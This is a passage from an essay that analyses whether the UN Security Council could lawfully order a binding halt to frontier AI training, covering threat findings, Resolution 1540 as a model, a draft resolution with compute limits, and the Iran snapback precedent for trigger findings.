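The strength of the Council's case would also depend on when it acted. If it acted before any model had shown a dangerous capability, its case would rest on forecasts about a lawful and profitable activity whose dangers experts dispute, which is close to the situation with climate change in 2021. If evaluators had shown that a model could give a novice working instructions for a pathogen, a dangerous model would already exist, and only its misuse or its copying by others would lie in the future. That is much closer to proliferation in 2004. A capability trigger would therefore supply evidence for the threat finding as well as set the date of a halt.

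The evidence may come only after a dangerous model exists. The Council could adopt the resolution earlier and have the duty to halt take effect only when the trigger is met. It would then need to find, on adoption, that the race towards such models was already a threat. That finding would go further than one about a tested model, but not obviously further than the one in Resolution 1540.

The Council has done little to establish what AI means for threat findings under Article 39. In September 2026 the NYU Center on International Cooperation listed this among five gaps in the Council's work and called the subject "underdeveloped". The subject is difficult partly because the Council was built to deal with identifiable actors and conduct it can attribute to them, while AI often involves private companies and systems that outsiders can't observe. The Center advises the Council to clarify how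 AI relates to Article 39. It prefers adapting the Council's existing tools because it thinks the permanent members are too divided to create a new body or agenda item for AI.

Council members can't yet agree even on steps well short of a threat finding. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes them as more aware of AI's effects on security but divided over the Council's role. On 31 December 2025, four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a statement that recalled the Council's primary responsibility for peace and promised to keep AI's implications for it under review. The statement took no position on how to govern AI, as the Stimson Center observes.

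### Rules for every state

A *general resolution* is a Council decision that places a lasting duty on all states about a type of conduct, whichever country or crisis is involved. Talmon compares two orders to freeze funds. In Resolution 1390 of 2002, the Council told all states to freeze the funds of Osama bin Laden, al-Qaida and the Taliban. In Resolution 1373, it told them to freeze the funds of anyone who commits or assists terrorist acts. The second order is general because it names nobody and has no end date. An order to halt AI training permanently would also be general.

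Resolution 1373 also required states to make financing terrorism a crime. Several of its provisions nearly copied a treaty on terrorist financing that had not yet taken effect because too few states had joined. States mostly welcomed the resolution. Thirty-seven of them discussed it in a debate in January 2002, and by Talmon's account none complained that the Council was legislating. Shock at the September 11 attacks surely helped. Perhaps it also helped that hardly any government wanted to defend the conduct the Council was banning, whereas many would want to defend AI training.

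The Council's next general resolutions, in 2002 and 2003, asked the International Criminal Court not to proceed for twelve months against UN peacekeepers and similar personnel from states outside the Court's treaty. Many states objected, partly because the Council had acted under Chapter VII without identifying any threat to the peace. According to Talmon, they did not dispute that the Council could impose general duties. To avoid the same objection, a halt resolution needs to identify the threat explicitly, even if the danger seems obvious to its drafters.

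### What Resolution 1540 requires

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) is the most likely model for an AI resolution because it deals with dangerous technology and reaches companies through national law. The first three of its twelve operative paragraphs contain its main obligations.

Paragraph 1 forbids states to support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce laws against such activity, including attempts, assistance and financing. Paragraph 3 requires domestic controls under which states account for sensitive items, protect them physically, police their borders and control exports, with checks on end users and penalties for breaches. The repeated words "appropriate" and "effective" leave each government a lot of room to decide what it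 has to do.

In paragraph 4 the Council sets up a committee of all its members, at first for two years, and calls on states to report to the committee within six months. Paragraph 5 leaves unchanged the rights and duties under the three main treaties on these weapons and the work of their inspectors. The wording is softer in paragraphs 6 to 10, where the Council encourages national control lists, invites offers of help for states that lack the means to comply, and calls for support for the treaties, contact with industry, dialogue, and cooperation against trafficking. In paragraph 11 the Council says it will monitor progress and may take further decisions, and in paragraph 12 it keeps the subject on its agenda.

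The permanent members settled much of the text of Resolution 1540 before others saw it. President George W. Bush called for such a resolution in a speech to the General Assembly in September 2003. According to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the United States circulated a draft to the other permanent members that December, and the five debated it for months before bringing in the elected members and the public. Dozens of states spoke at the Council's open debate on 22 April 2004, and the Council adopted the resolution unanimously six days later.

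Resolution 1540 took about seven months from Bush's speech to the vote. That is faster than most treaties but much slower than Resolution 1373, which took seventeen days. The seven-month timeline is probably the better guide for AI, because drafters would also have to settle technical definitions and might lack the urgency that a recent catastrophe creates.

### The case against Council lawmaking

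The 2004 debate was the first in which many states said that the Council should not make general law. India had basic concerns about the Council's growing tendency to take on wider powers to legislate for the international community. In a letter the day before the vote, it wrote that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. Egypt denied that the Council had any legislative authority, and Indonesia called global legislation inconsistent with the Charter. Pakistan, then an elected member, doubted that a body where five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should oversee non-proliferation, but it voted for the resolution.

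*"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) reports that, of the five permanent members, only Britain said much about the question of the Council's mandate. Britain denied that the resolution was legislation and presented it as a cooperative way to strengthen existing treaties. Paragraph 5 made that argument plausible. The same argument would not be available for AI, because there is no treaty limiting frontier training for the Council to strengthen. Under the endorsement view, there would at least be a US-Chinese agreement, but India would not have signed it.

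Some of the resentment was about fairness, and it lasted. At another open debate in February 2007, Cuba, Indonesia, Iran and South Africa complained that the world was pursuing non-proliferation and neglecting disarmament. A training halt would invite the same complaint, even if its terms treated all states alike. Companies in the United States and China would keep the most capable models and could go on selling access to them, while everyone else lost the chance to catch up.

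Matthew Happold, writing in 2003 about Resolution 1373, argued that Chapter VII allows the Council to act only on specific situations and conflicts. On that reading, the Council could order a country to close a particular laboratory that threatened its neighbours, but it could not regulate laboratories everywhere. Rosand replied in *The Security Council As "Global Legislator"* (2004) that the Charter contains no such restriction, and that reading one into it would leave the Council unable to deal with threats that have no fixed place or end date. But Rosand wanted safeguards so that most states would regard the power as legitimate and cooperate.

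The Charter's text favours Rosand's argument. Article 39 refers to "any threat to the peace", and Article 41 doesn't say that measures must be aimed at a named country. Talmon's further argument is less convincing. He says that if the Council can freeze the funds of everyone behind a particular terrorist act, it can do the same for terrorist acts in general. But an order about one attack or group ends when the Council has dealt with it, whereas a general duty may last indefinitely because the permanent members can block its repeal. A training halt with an end date would avoid much of this problem.

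Talmon also answers two broader objections. One is that the Council is unrepresentative. He replies that this is equally true when it authorises war, which needs at least as much legitimacy as a rule on bank accounts. The other is that international law rests on consent. He replies that states consented in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions. Both replies are legally sound, but they would do little to placate a government that joined the UN in 1945 or 1960 and now learned that its consent extended to closing a data centre.

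Scholars disagree about what later practice shows. In 2014 the Council required states to criminalise travel abroad for terrorist purposes, and in 2017 it required them to collect data on airline passengers. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking stock*, treats such resolutions as practice that helps to interpret Article 41, and thinks states have become more willing to accept general duties in counter-terrorism. Wang, by contrast, thinks the Council learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540 and has largely avoided legislating for a decade. Wang denies that the Council has legislative power but still regards the existing resolutions as binding. A lawyer might therefore consider an AI resolution an improper use of the Council's powers and still accept that states had to obey it.

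Both could be right, since counter-terrorism is where general rules have met least resistance, and acceptance there may not carry over to AI. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) defends general rules on non-proliferation because the subject is well defined, closely linked to international peace and suited to uniform duties. AI training suits uniform duties reasonably well, since every state can apply the same limit on computing power, but it is harder to define. A nuclear warhead is dangerous whoever holds it, while two models trained with the same amount of computation may differ greatly in what they can do.

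Under the limits Talmon sets out, the Council may make general rules only to maintain international peace and security, and each duty it imposes must have a genuine link to that purpose. It could restrict payments to terrorists, for example, but not regulate finance in general. Similarly, it could restrict training that might produce a weapon-making model, but not regulate the whole AI industry. Talmon also names proportionality and respect for existing treaties as limits. The more harmless research a halt stopped, the harder it would be to justify as proportionate.

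### Extending Resolution 1540 to AI

A government that wanted to avoid another argument about Council lawmaking might try to bring AI under Resolution 1540. Part of this needs no new vote, because the resolution already requires controls over "related materials", which include technology on a state's control list that could be used to design or produce the weapons the resolution covers. A state could list the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of a model that could help design a biological weapon. Its duties to secure such items and control their export would then arguably apply to those weights. The Council's 1540 committee, whose mandate runs until 2032, could encourage states to do this.

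That would guard against the theft and export of dangerous models, but it would not stop anyone training them. The resolution aims to keep weapons from non-state actors, which it defines as people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority. A licensed company could say it was acting under such authority, and a government laboratory falls outside the definition. The resolution also would not cover a model that was dangerous for reasons unrelated to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

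To turn Resolution 1540 into a training halt, the Council would have to adopt new definitions and duties, which would face the same risk of a veto as a separate resolution. Amending it would also give governments that have disliked the resolution since 2004 a chance to contest its existing text. A separate resolution modeled on 1540 would be safer for both nonproliferation and the AI halt.

### Drafting a halt

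After a preamble with the threat finding and the words "Acting under Chapter VII", the operative part of such a resolution might read:

1. *Decides* that all States shall prevent anyone in their territory or under their jurisdiction, including their own agencies, from training an AI model above the limit in paragraph 2;
2. *Decides* that the limit is 10²⁵ operations, counting all computation that goes into the model and into any earlier model it builds on;
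3. *Decides* that paragraph 1 shall take effect 48 hours after a trigger finding under the Annex, and that States shall then ensure the suspension of any run above the limit;
4. *Decides* that all States shall, within 90 days of the adoption of this resolution, give a national authority the legal power to stop training runs, and shall declare to a Committee of the Council every data centre able to reach the limit within 30 days;
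5. *Decides* that the halt shall end twelve months after it takes effect, unless the Council extends it.

Paragraph 1 has to specify who must stop training. Resolution 1540 deals with non-state actors, so its duties place little burden on the nuclear powers. A halt limited to non-state actors would let a government keep training in its own laboratories, or put a company's researchers under state contract. Including state agencies closes that gap, but the permanent members would then be restricting their own military and intelligence services. The words "in their territory or under their jurisdiction" cover companies that rent computing power abroad, making both the host government and the company's home government responsible so that neither can shift responsibility to the other.

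Setting the computation limit in paragraph 2 is the hardest choice. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took less than a third of 10²⁵ to train, so a halt at 10²⁵ would have left its developer free to train a successor with three times the computation. Developers don't always publish how much computation they use, so the Council would need to obtain those figures before it could tell which models a given limit would stop.

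A lower limit, such as the MIRI draft's 10²⁴, would catch more dangerous training but also more harmless work, and would be harder to defend as proportionate. Because algorithms keep improving, any fixed limit would allow more capable models each year. The Council could include scheduled reductions or let a technical body adjust the limit. The phrase "all computation that goes into the model" is also ambiguous, because developers often use an existing model to produce training data for a new one. The Council would have to specify whether that computation counts.

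Paragraph 3 leaves the list of capabilities to an annex, which would have to specify tests precise enough that two laboratories running them would get the same result. Whether the Council can delegate the trigger finding is a separate legal question. The 48-hour grace period is a mistake that drafters could easily make. At the rate MIRI's report assumes, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete 10²⁵ operations in about 29 hours, so a developer could start a forbidden run after the finding and finish it before the halt began. A ban on new runs would have to apply at once, with the grace period only for shutting down existing runs in an orderly way and saving their state.

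Paragraph 4 comes into force well before any halt, because a government without legal powers over data centres could not stop a training run at short notice. Most parliaments would probably need more than ninety days to pass the necessary laws. The definition of a data centre would also exempt sites with fewer than about 4,000 H100s from the duty to declare, since by MIRI's figures that is roughly how many could reach 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. Yet 1,000 chips could reach the limit in about four months. The Council would have to accept either far more declarations or a gap that a patient developer could use.

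The halt's duration, set in paragraph 5, determines how a permanent member could later use its veto. It could end a one-year halt by vetoing an extension, or keep an open-ended halt in force by vetoing its repeal. An end date makes the resolution easier to defend as an emergency measure and would reassure states that fear a permanent freeze. But a developer with a friendly government in Washington or Beijing might prepare its next training run and wait for that government to veto the extension.

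### What would settle the dispute

No court routinely reviews Council decisions. The International Court of Justice said in the Namibia opinion that it has no power of judicial review over UN bodies, although it did consider objections to the resolutions before it. A state sanctioned for ignoring a halt could try to bring a case, but it would need a treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction. Libya brought such a case after the Lockerbie bombing and never got a final ruling.

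Companies might get a quicker ruling from regional or national courts, though only on the laws that carry out the Council's order. In 2008 the EU's highest court struck down a European regulation that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a Council terrorism list, because he had been given no fair chance to contest the listing. The court did not review the Council's resolution itself. A similar judgment against a national training ban would leave the state bound by the Council's order but unable to enforce it against the company that had won.

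An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice would settle more. The General Assembly can request one on any legal question, and no state can veto the request. It could ask now whether Chapter VII allows the Council to require all states to prevent a defined kind of AI training. The Court has long held that it may answer abstract questions, though it can decline. The Namibia opinion took less than a year, while the opinion on climate change took more than two years from the Assembly's request in March 2023. An opinion would not bind states, but a government would find it much harder to call a halt unlawful if the Court had already said it was lawful.

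Without an opinion, the reaction of states would decide the matter. *UNSC and the Rule of Law* (2017), from New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ), describes the ultimate checks on the Council as political and advises it to keep extraordinary powers for extraordinary purposes. IILJ's earlier *The Security Council as World Legislator?* (2006) says states can simply refuse to comply if the Council stretches its powers beyond credibility. If governments passed the necessary laws without protest, as many did after Resolution 1373, their practice would become strong evidence that the Charter allows a halt. If India and several other states with large data centres refused, lawyers could disagree about Article 39 for years while the training continued.

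## Can another body's finding set off a binding halt?

The draft resolution above leaves the trigger finding to a body other than the Council, so no permanent member could veto the halt when that finding is made. Whether the Council may do this depends on the law of *delegation*, which covers giving some of its Chapter VII powers to another body or to states. The closest precedent is *snapback*, a rule under which UN sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used it in 2025, but Russia, China and Iran still reject the result.

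### What the Council can hand over

The Council already lets other bodies decide whom its orders affect. For example, a committee chooses the names on the Council's list of al-Qaida and Islamic State associates. When the committee adds a person or group, every state must freeze their assets, even though the Council itself never voted on the name.

The committee is only a partial model for a trigger finding. It has the same fifteen members as the Council, and sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so any member can block a name. Sievers and Daws (2020) note in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme* that some committees have avoided deadlock through "negative consensus", under which a decision passes unless all the members agree to reject it.

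Since 2011, a name comes off the al-Qaida sanctions list sixty days after the list's independent ombudsperson recommends removing it, unless the whole committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the case to the Council. One person's judgment can therefore change what every state must do. But a finding that triggered an AI training halt would impose restrictions on an industry rather than lift them from one individual.

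Danesh Sarooshi's 1999 book, *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security*, sets out the limits on delegation. It starts from a rule in some national legal systems that whoever holds a delegated power may not delegate it further. UN members gave the Council its powers, so the Council may let others exercise them only if it specifies the objective clearly and keeps overall authority and control. Sarooshi thinks the Council can't delegate the threat finding at all, because the permanent members were always supposed to be able to veto a decision that a threat exists or has ended.

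The European Court of Human Rights relied on much the same theory in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007), two cases about KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo. An unexploded NATO bomb had killed one of Behrami's sons and injured another, and KFOR officers had detained Saramati. Before the Court could hear complaints against the European states that had sent the troops, it had to decide whether KFOR was exercising powers that the Council had lawfully delegated.

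The Court mainly asked whether the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and handed over only operational command, and it concluded that the Council had. The Council could delegate the power, and had done so expressly and in advance in Resolution 1244 of 1999. The resolution defined KFOR's objectives, roles and means precisely enough, and KFOR's leaders had to report to the Council. A single permanent member could have kept the mandate going by vetoing its termination, but the Court did not think this alone showed that the Council had lost control. This reasoning would help a standing order to halt training, since any permanent member could also veto its repeal.

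Lawyers criticised the decision heavily, mostly because the Court held the UN responsible for KFOR's conduct instead of the states that supplied the troops. In 2011, the same court held the United Kingdom responsible in a case about a man British forces had interned in Iraq. Messineo (2011), in *Things Could Only Get Better*, concludes that *Behrami* is no longer good law on that question. Messineo also doubts Sarooshi's theory, partly because it treats the Council as controlling a force because it should. But the 2011 case did not decide what the Council may delegate, so the conditions in *Behrami* remain a useful checklist for drafters.

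A trigger finding could meet most of those conditions if the Council named the body, put the tests in an annex, required an immediate report and kept the power to overrule the result. To respect Sarooshi's limit as well, the Council should make the threat finding itself when it adopts the resolution and leave the other body to decide a question of fact, such as whether a model has passed the tests.

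A critic could object that the body would be deciding when the threat begins, because the danger is hypothetical until a model passes the test. This objection would be serious if the annex required the body to judge whether a model "poses an unacceptable risk", since the Charter gives that political judgment to the Council. It would be much weaker if the annex required the body to measure whether novices with access to the model completed a specified laboratory task more often than novices without it, by a stated margin.

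### Findings that have changed sanctions

The Council has let outside findings change its sanctions before. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) gives several examples. In 1995 the Council decided that some sanctions from the Yugoslav wars would end a fixed time after the UN Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. In 1999 it decided that certain sanctions on the Taliban would end once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden.

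Resolution 943 of 1994 is closer to what an AI halt would need. It would suspend some sanctions for 100 days if the co-chairmen of a conference on the former Yugoslavia certified certain facts. The suspension would end within five days if the Secretary-General then made certain findings. Someone outside the Council could therefore bring binding measures back into force, but only measures the Council had already imposed on a particular country.

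Galbraith argues that clauses like these are lawful if they protect adequately against arbitrary use, either through the kind of body that can trigger them or through the standard it must apply. The Secretary-General can have fairly wide discretion because the office has legal duties to the UN and good reasons to act responsibly, while a single state must be held to a stricter standard.

Galbraith also disagrees with Sarooshi about whether the Council may let others decide that a threat has ended. Galbraith sees no reason why the Council couldn't delegate this decision, since ending extraordinary measures is a more modest power than starting them. Supporters of an AI halt can't use this argument, because the other body's finding would start the restrictions. They would have to argue that the Council had already imposed a conditional halt and that the other body only reported that the condition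 had been met.

More often, an outside finding only brings a case to the Council. The IAEA's statute requires its Board of Governors to report a state's non-compliance with nuclear safeguards to the Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Council doesn't have to act on the report. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints, the Council emphasised that it "will determine" whether non-compliance is a threat to the peace.

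The same resolution encouraged exporters of nuclear goods to require buyers to agree that the supplier would have a right to demand the return of its material and equipment if the Board found the buyer in non-compliance. Governments could do something similar with AI chips by writing export licences that lapse on a trigger finding. They wouldn't need the Council for that, but such licences wouldn't affect chips that developers already own outright.

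### How snapback reversed the veto

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme, under inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties to the agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union.

The governments most worried about Iranian cheating feared that once the Council lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto a new resolution to restore them. But leaving the sanctions in place would have given Iran little reason to agree. The negotiators therefore changed the question on which the Council would vote.

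All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015 (United Nations (2015)). The resolution endorsed the Iran nuclear deal and provided that the earlier sanctions would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken certain steps. When the IAEA made that report in January 2016, the Council's Iran sanctions committee and its panel of experts ceased to exist, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website on the Council's working methods.

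Paragraphs 11 and 12 of the resolution set out the snapback procedure. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of an issue it believed was "significant non-performance" of commitments. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted the draft, the six old resolutions would apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

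Sievers and Daws call this a mirror image of the usual procedure. The draft was to *keep the sanctions lifted*, so a veto by the United States, Britain or France would bring them back. So would fewer than nine votes in favour, which gave the elected members some influence.

Galbraith thought the clause gave enough protection against arbitrary use, but only barely, because a single state could act on its own belief. That belief had to be in good faith. If it plainly wasn't, Galbraith argued, other states could treat the notice as invalid and refuse to restore the sanctions. But nobody was responsible for deciding whether a notice was valid, and both attempts to use snapback ended in a dispute over the notice's validity.

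### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018. By January 2020 John Bolton, a former US national security adviser, was arguing that the United States could still start the snapback process. European governments disagreed because the resolution gave that right to a "participant State", and the United States was no longer one.

On 14 August 2020 the Council rejected an American draft resolution to extend an expiring arms embargo on Iran. Only the Dominican Republic voted for it with the United States. Six days later the United States gave notice under Resolution 2231. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members opposed the move, successive Council presidents declined to act on it, and the Council never voted. The United States declared in September that the sanctions had returned, but few governments agreed.

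The deal's remaining parties maintained that Resolution 2231 was still "fully in force", according to a United Nations report, and the next US administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. The attempt had failed because states disagreed about who counted as a participant. A resolution on AI that let "states with frontier developers" trigger a halt would risk a similar dispute, since states could disagree about which developers qualified. The resolution would be safer if it named the states or the office and set out what happens if one of them leaves the arrangement.

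### The return of sanctions in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom had stayed in the deal, so their standing was much stronger. They gave notice on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. South Korea, as Council president, submitted the required draft to keep the sanctions lifted.

*UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for the draft on 19 September. Nine members, including the three Western permanent members, voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft would have failed even without a veto because it received only four votes.

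Reversing the question still decided the outcome. If the Council had voted on a draft to restore the sanctions, and every member had kept its position, the draft would have got exactly the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China could have vetoed it.

A week later Russia and China proposed delaying the sanctions until 18 April 2026 to give diplomacy more time, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025) summarises. The Council rejected this too, and each member voted as before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Under Resolution 2231, the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

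Russia, China and Iran rejected this. They said the European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not properly followed its dispute procedure, so their notice had no effect. On that view, Resolution 2231 ran its full term and expired on 18 October 2025, and the old sanctions never came back.

The European case looks stronger on the text. Paragraph 11 requires only that a participant state *believe* there is significant non-performance, and Iran had by then gone far beyond the deal's limits on uranium enrichment. The three governments had also started the dispute procedure in January 2020, although the parties then extended its deadline indefinitely. But no court has ruled on the dispute, and Russia and China can act on their own view without a ruling.

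### Where snapback stands in late 2026

A year after UN sanctions on Iran returned, Council members were still disagreeing about who would monitor them. The IAEA's Board voted on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance. The next day, Russia and China were resisting efforts to reactivate the UN sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

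The mandate of the experts who assist that committee was due to end on 26 September. On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend it. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), the Russian delegation told the meeting that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue when Resolution 2231 expired. Iran welcomed the vetoes, according to *Russia, China veto rejects 'political abuse' of UNSC* (2026) from its state broadcaster, Press TV.

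Western governments therefore treat the six resolutions as binding on every UN member, while two permanent members treat them as no longer in force. Under snapback, a veto couldn't stop the sanctions from returning, but it could still block the ordinary resolution needed to extend the experts' mandate. A training halt would have the same weakness if its inspectors needed a new mandate every year. The Council would do better to make the inspectors' mandate last as long as the halt, so that a permanent member couldn't end inspections while the halt was still in force.

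### Three designs for an AI halt

The simplest design is a *fresh vote*. The named body makes the trigger finding and sends it to the Council, which decides whether to order a halt. IAEA referrals work this way. The Council could have a text ready and agree in advance to meet within a day, but each permanent member would keep its veto.

Under an *automatic halt*, the Council adopts the order beforehand and the finding activates it without another vote. A government that opposes the halt would have to persuade the Council to repeal the order, and any permanent member could veto the repeal. David Caron, a legal scholar whose work Galbraith builds on, called this power a "reverse veto".

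A *cancellable halt* also starts with the finding, but the Council must vote within a set time on whether to cancel it. The Council could use its ordinary voting rule, as it did for snapback, which would let any permanent member block the cancellation. Or it could let any nine members cancel the halt, even if permanent members object.

Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, the danger is real and twelve members want a halt, but the United States and two allies oppose it because the model belongs to an American company. In the second, the finding is a mistake and thirteen members want training to continue, but Russia wants to keep its rivals' laboratories shut, and one member abstains.

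| Design | Real danger | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh vote | 12 votes for a halt, 3 against. The US veto defeats it. | 1 vote for a halt, 13 against. No halt. |
| Automatic halt | The halt begins. A draft to repeal it gets 3 votes and fails. | The halt begins. Repeal gets 13 votes, but Russia vetoes it. |
| Cancellable halt, ordinary voting rule | The halt begins. A draft to cancel it gets 3 votes and fails. | The halt begins. Cancellation gets 13 votes, but Russia vetoes it. |
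| Cancellable halt, any nine votes cancel | The halt begins. Only 3 members vote to cancel it, so it continues. | The halt begins. 13 members vote to cancel it, so it ends. |

The automatic halt and the cancellable halt with ordinary voting produce the same results, because the Council can always try to repeal its own order. The cancellable halt only adds a guaranteed vote by a deadline. That vote would make governments state their positions publicly, but a permanent member that found the halt useful could still veto cancelling it after a false alarm.

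Letting any nine members cancel gives the right result in both cases. But Article 27 of the Charter requires the permanent members' concurrence for substantive decisions. Galbraith argues in *The Security Council Resolution on the Iran Deal* (Opinio Juris, 2015) that the Council can make a modified vote a condition for ending a resolution, just as it can set an end date. The permanent members would have accepted the condition when they let the original resolution pass. Caron had proposed a similar rule in 1993, which would let a large majority of the Council end a resolution with no member able to veto it. Galbraith's argument seems sound, though the Council would be relying on it for a far more contentious measure than an end date.

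The other choice is how soon the halt takes effect. Under snapback, the Council had 30 days before sanctions returned. At the rate in Scher and colleagues' report, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 25 training runs of 10²⁵ operations in that time. A halt would therefore have to begin immediately, and the Council would vote on cancelling it perhaps two weeks later. Developers can save a run and resume it, so a mistaken two-week stop would mostly mean idle chips and a delayed product. The effects of training a dangerous model for two more weeks could be much harder to undo.

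Galbraith points out a related risk in resolutions that authorise force. If an authorisation ended sixty days after someone triggered its termination, the states using force might escalate to achieve their aims before it expired. AI developers who expected a trigger finding might similarly rush a training run before the halt began. Confidential testing would help, since developers could not rush to beat a finding they didn't expect, but many would know from their own tests how close a model was to the trigger.

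### Who could make the finding

The UN already has an expert body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which member states agreed to set up in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) includes the panel among efforts to understand what civilian AI means for peace and security. Under General Assembly Resolution 79/325, the panel covers only non-military AI. Its forty experts assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and produce an annual summary report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

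The panel published its Preliminary Report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says the report stressed an urgent need for guardrails and gave evidence of human rights violations and of growing harm to women and children. The report is advice for governments, and the panel's present mandate allows it only to advise.

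An advisory body could still make a trigger finding in principle. The IAEA had no power over the Council, but its 2016 report ended sanctions because the Council had decided in advance that the report would have this effect. But the panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, while a trigger finding could require new tests of an unreleased model within days. The panel has no right to inspect such a model. A report that automatically stopped training would also be hard to call non-prescriptive.

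The General Assembly could give the panel a wider mandate without facing a veto, but it couldn't oblige governments or companies to provide access to their models. The Council could, but it would first have to overcome American distrust of the panel. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026.

The Secretary-General has the best precedents, because the Secretary-General's findings served as the trigger in the resolutions on the Taliban and the former Yugoslavia. The office has little expertise in testing AI, so the Secretary-General would have to rely on a technical body and might do little more than pass on its result. The permanent members might find the Secretary-General a reassuring choice, because the Council recommends each new one and any permanent member can veto a candidate.

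A group of states could instead hold the power to trigger a halt, as under Resolution 2231. If any one of them could start a halt, a country far behind in AI would be tempted to stop the leaders. Requiring the American and Chinese testing bodies to agree would remove that temptation, but either government could then block the finding, so the halt would again depend on the consent of both.

Private evaluation companies probably have the most relevant skills outside the developers. Galbraith thinks there is a good argument that the Council can't lawfully delegate to private actors the power to end a resolution, and the argument seems at least as strong for the power to start a halt. Private evaluators could run the tests while a public body checked the results and signed the finding. The evaluators would need to be independent of the developer and its competitors, since either could gain or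 lose billions of dollars from the result.

A new international agency with inspectors and its own test facilities would be the best choice, if governments were willing to create one. According to a United Nations page on Resolution 2231, the Council required the IAEA's head to report whenever there were "reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern", and the new agency could have a similar duty. A required report is easier to defend under pressure than an optional one. A finding that triggers a halt would need a stricter standard than reasonable grounds, but the agency could use the lower standard to warn the Council that a model was getting close to the trigger.

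### Giving up a future veto

A permanent member that accepted an automatic halt would give up its veto before knowing whose model would trigger it. It is reasonable to doubt that any of the five would do this, but Russia and China did something like it in 2015, when they voted for a resolution that let any one of their Western rivals bring back sanctions over their objections. Galbraith notes that none of the fifteen members questioned the legality or wisdom of the clause at the meeting.

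The 2015 bargain was much easier to accept than a similar one for an AI halt would be. The sanctions applied to Iran, so Russia and China risked some trade and influence but not their own industries. They had also voted for the main original sanctions resolutions. The snapback clause lasted only ten years, they could use it too, and accepting it got them a nuclear agreement they wanted. For an AI halt, the United States and China would each have to give up a veto that protected their own companies.

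Galbraith explains why permanent members accept such clauses. A government with doubts about a resolution fears that it will be unable to end it later, so a way out makes it more willing to vote yes. An automatic halt makes it less willing, because leaving becomes harder. A doubtful government might prefer a halt that lasts two weeks and continues only if no permanent member objects. That would only delay the veto, but the government would have to use it in public, after the test results had come out, and developers would have stopped training in the meantime.

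A government might also have domestic reasons to commit itself early. Galbraith suggests that leaders sometimes prefer to limit their own later choices. A president who expected intense lobbying from AI companies during a crisis might find it easier to accept a halt before anyone knew which company it would hurt most.

Events since September 2025 have made a new bargain harder to reach. Russia and China have seen Western governments use a reversed veto against their wishes, and would probably insist on stricter conditions before agreeing to another. The United States has seen them reject the outcome of a procedure they voted for. Before agreeing to stop its own companies on another body's finding, Washington would want a way to check that Chinese companies had stopped too.

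## Would the permanent members allow it?

Every design in the previous section requires the five permanent members to let an order through at least once. Most of the companies that would have to stop training are based in two of those countries, the United States and China. The Council has discussed AI in at least five public meetings since 2023, so all five governments have stated their views, and none is reported to have asked for a halt.

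### Meetings without decisions

At the Council's first formal meeting on AI, which Britain called in July 2023, the United States objected to governments using AI for censorship and repression, while China wanted to keep AI from turning into a "runaway horse", according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. The United States convened the next meeting in December 2024, under the Biden administration. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree quickly on "international guard-rails", and Russia warned against Western-led rules, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*.

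Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the September 2025 debate, chaired by South Korea's president, as the Council's third formal meeting on AI. States outside the Council could also speak, and Morocco suggested an approach like Resolution 1540 for AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) mentions the idea in a footnote. Morocco's suggestion was a step towards binding rules, but like Resolution 1540 itself, it would probably not cover companies training AI with their government's approval.

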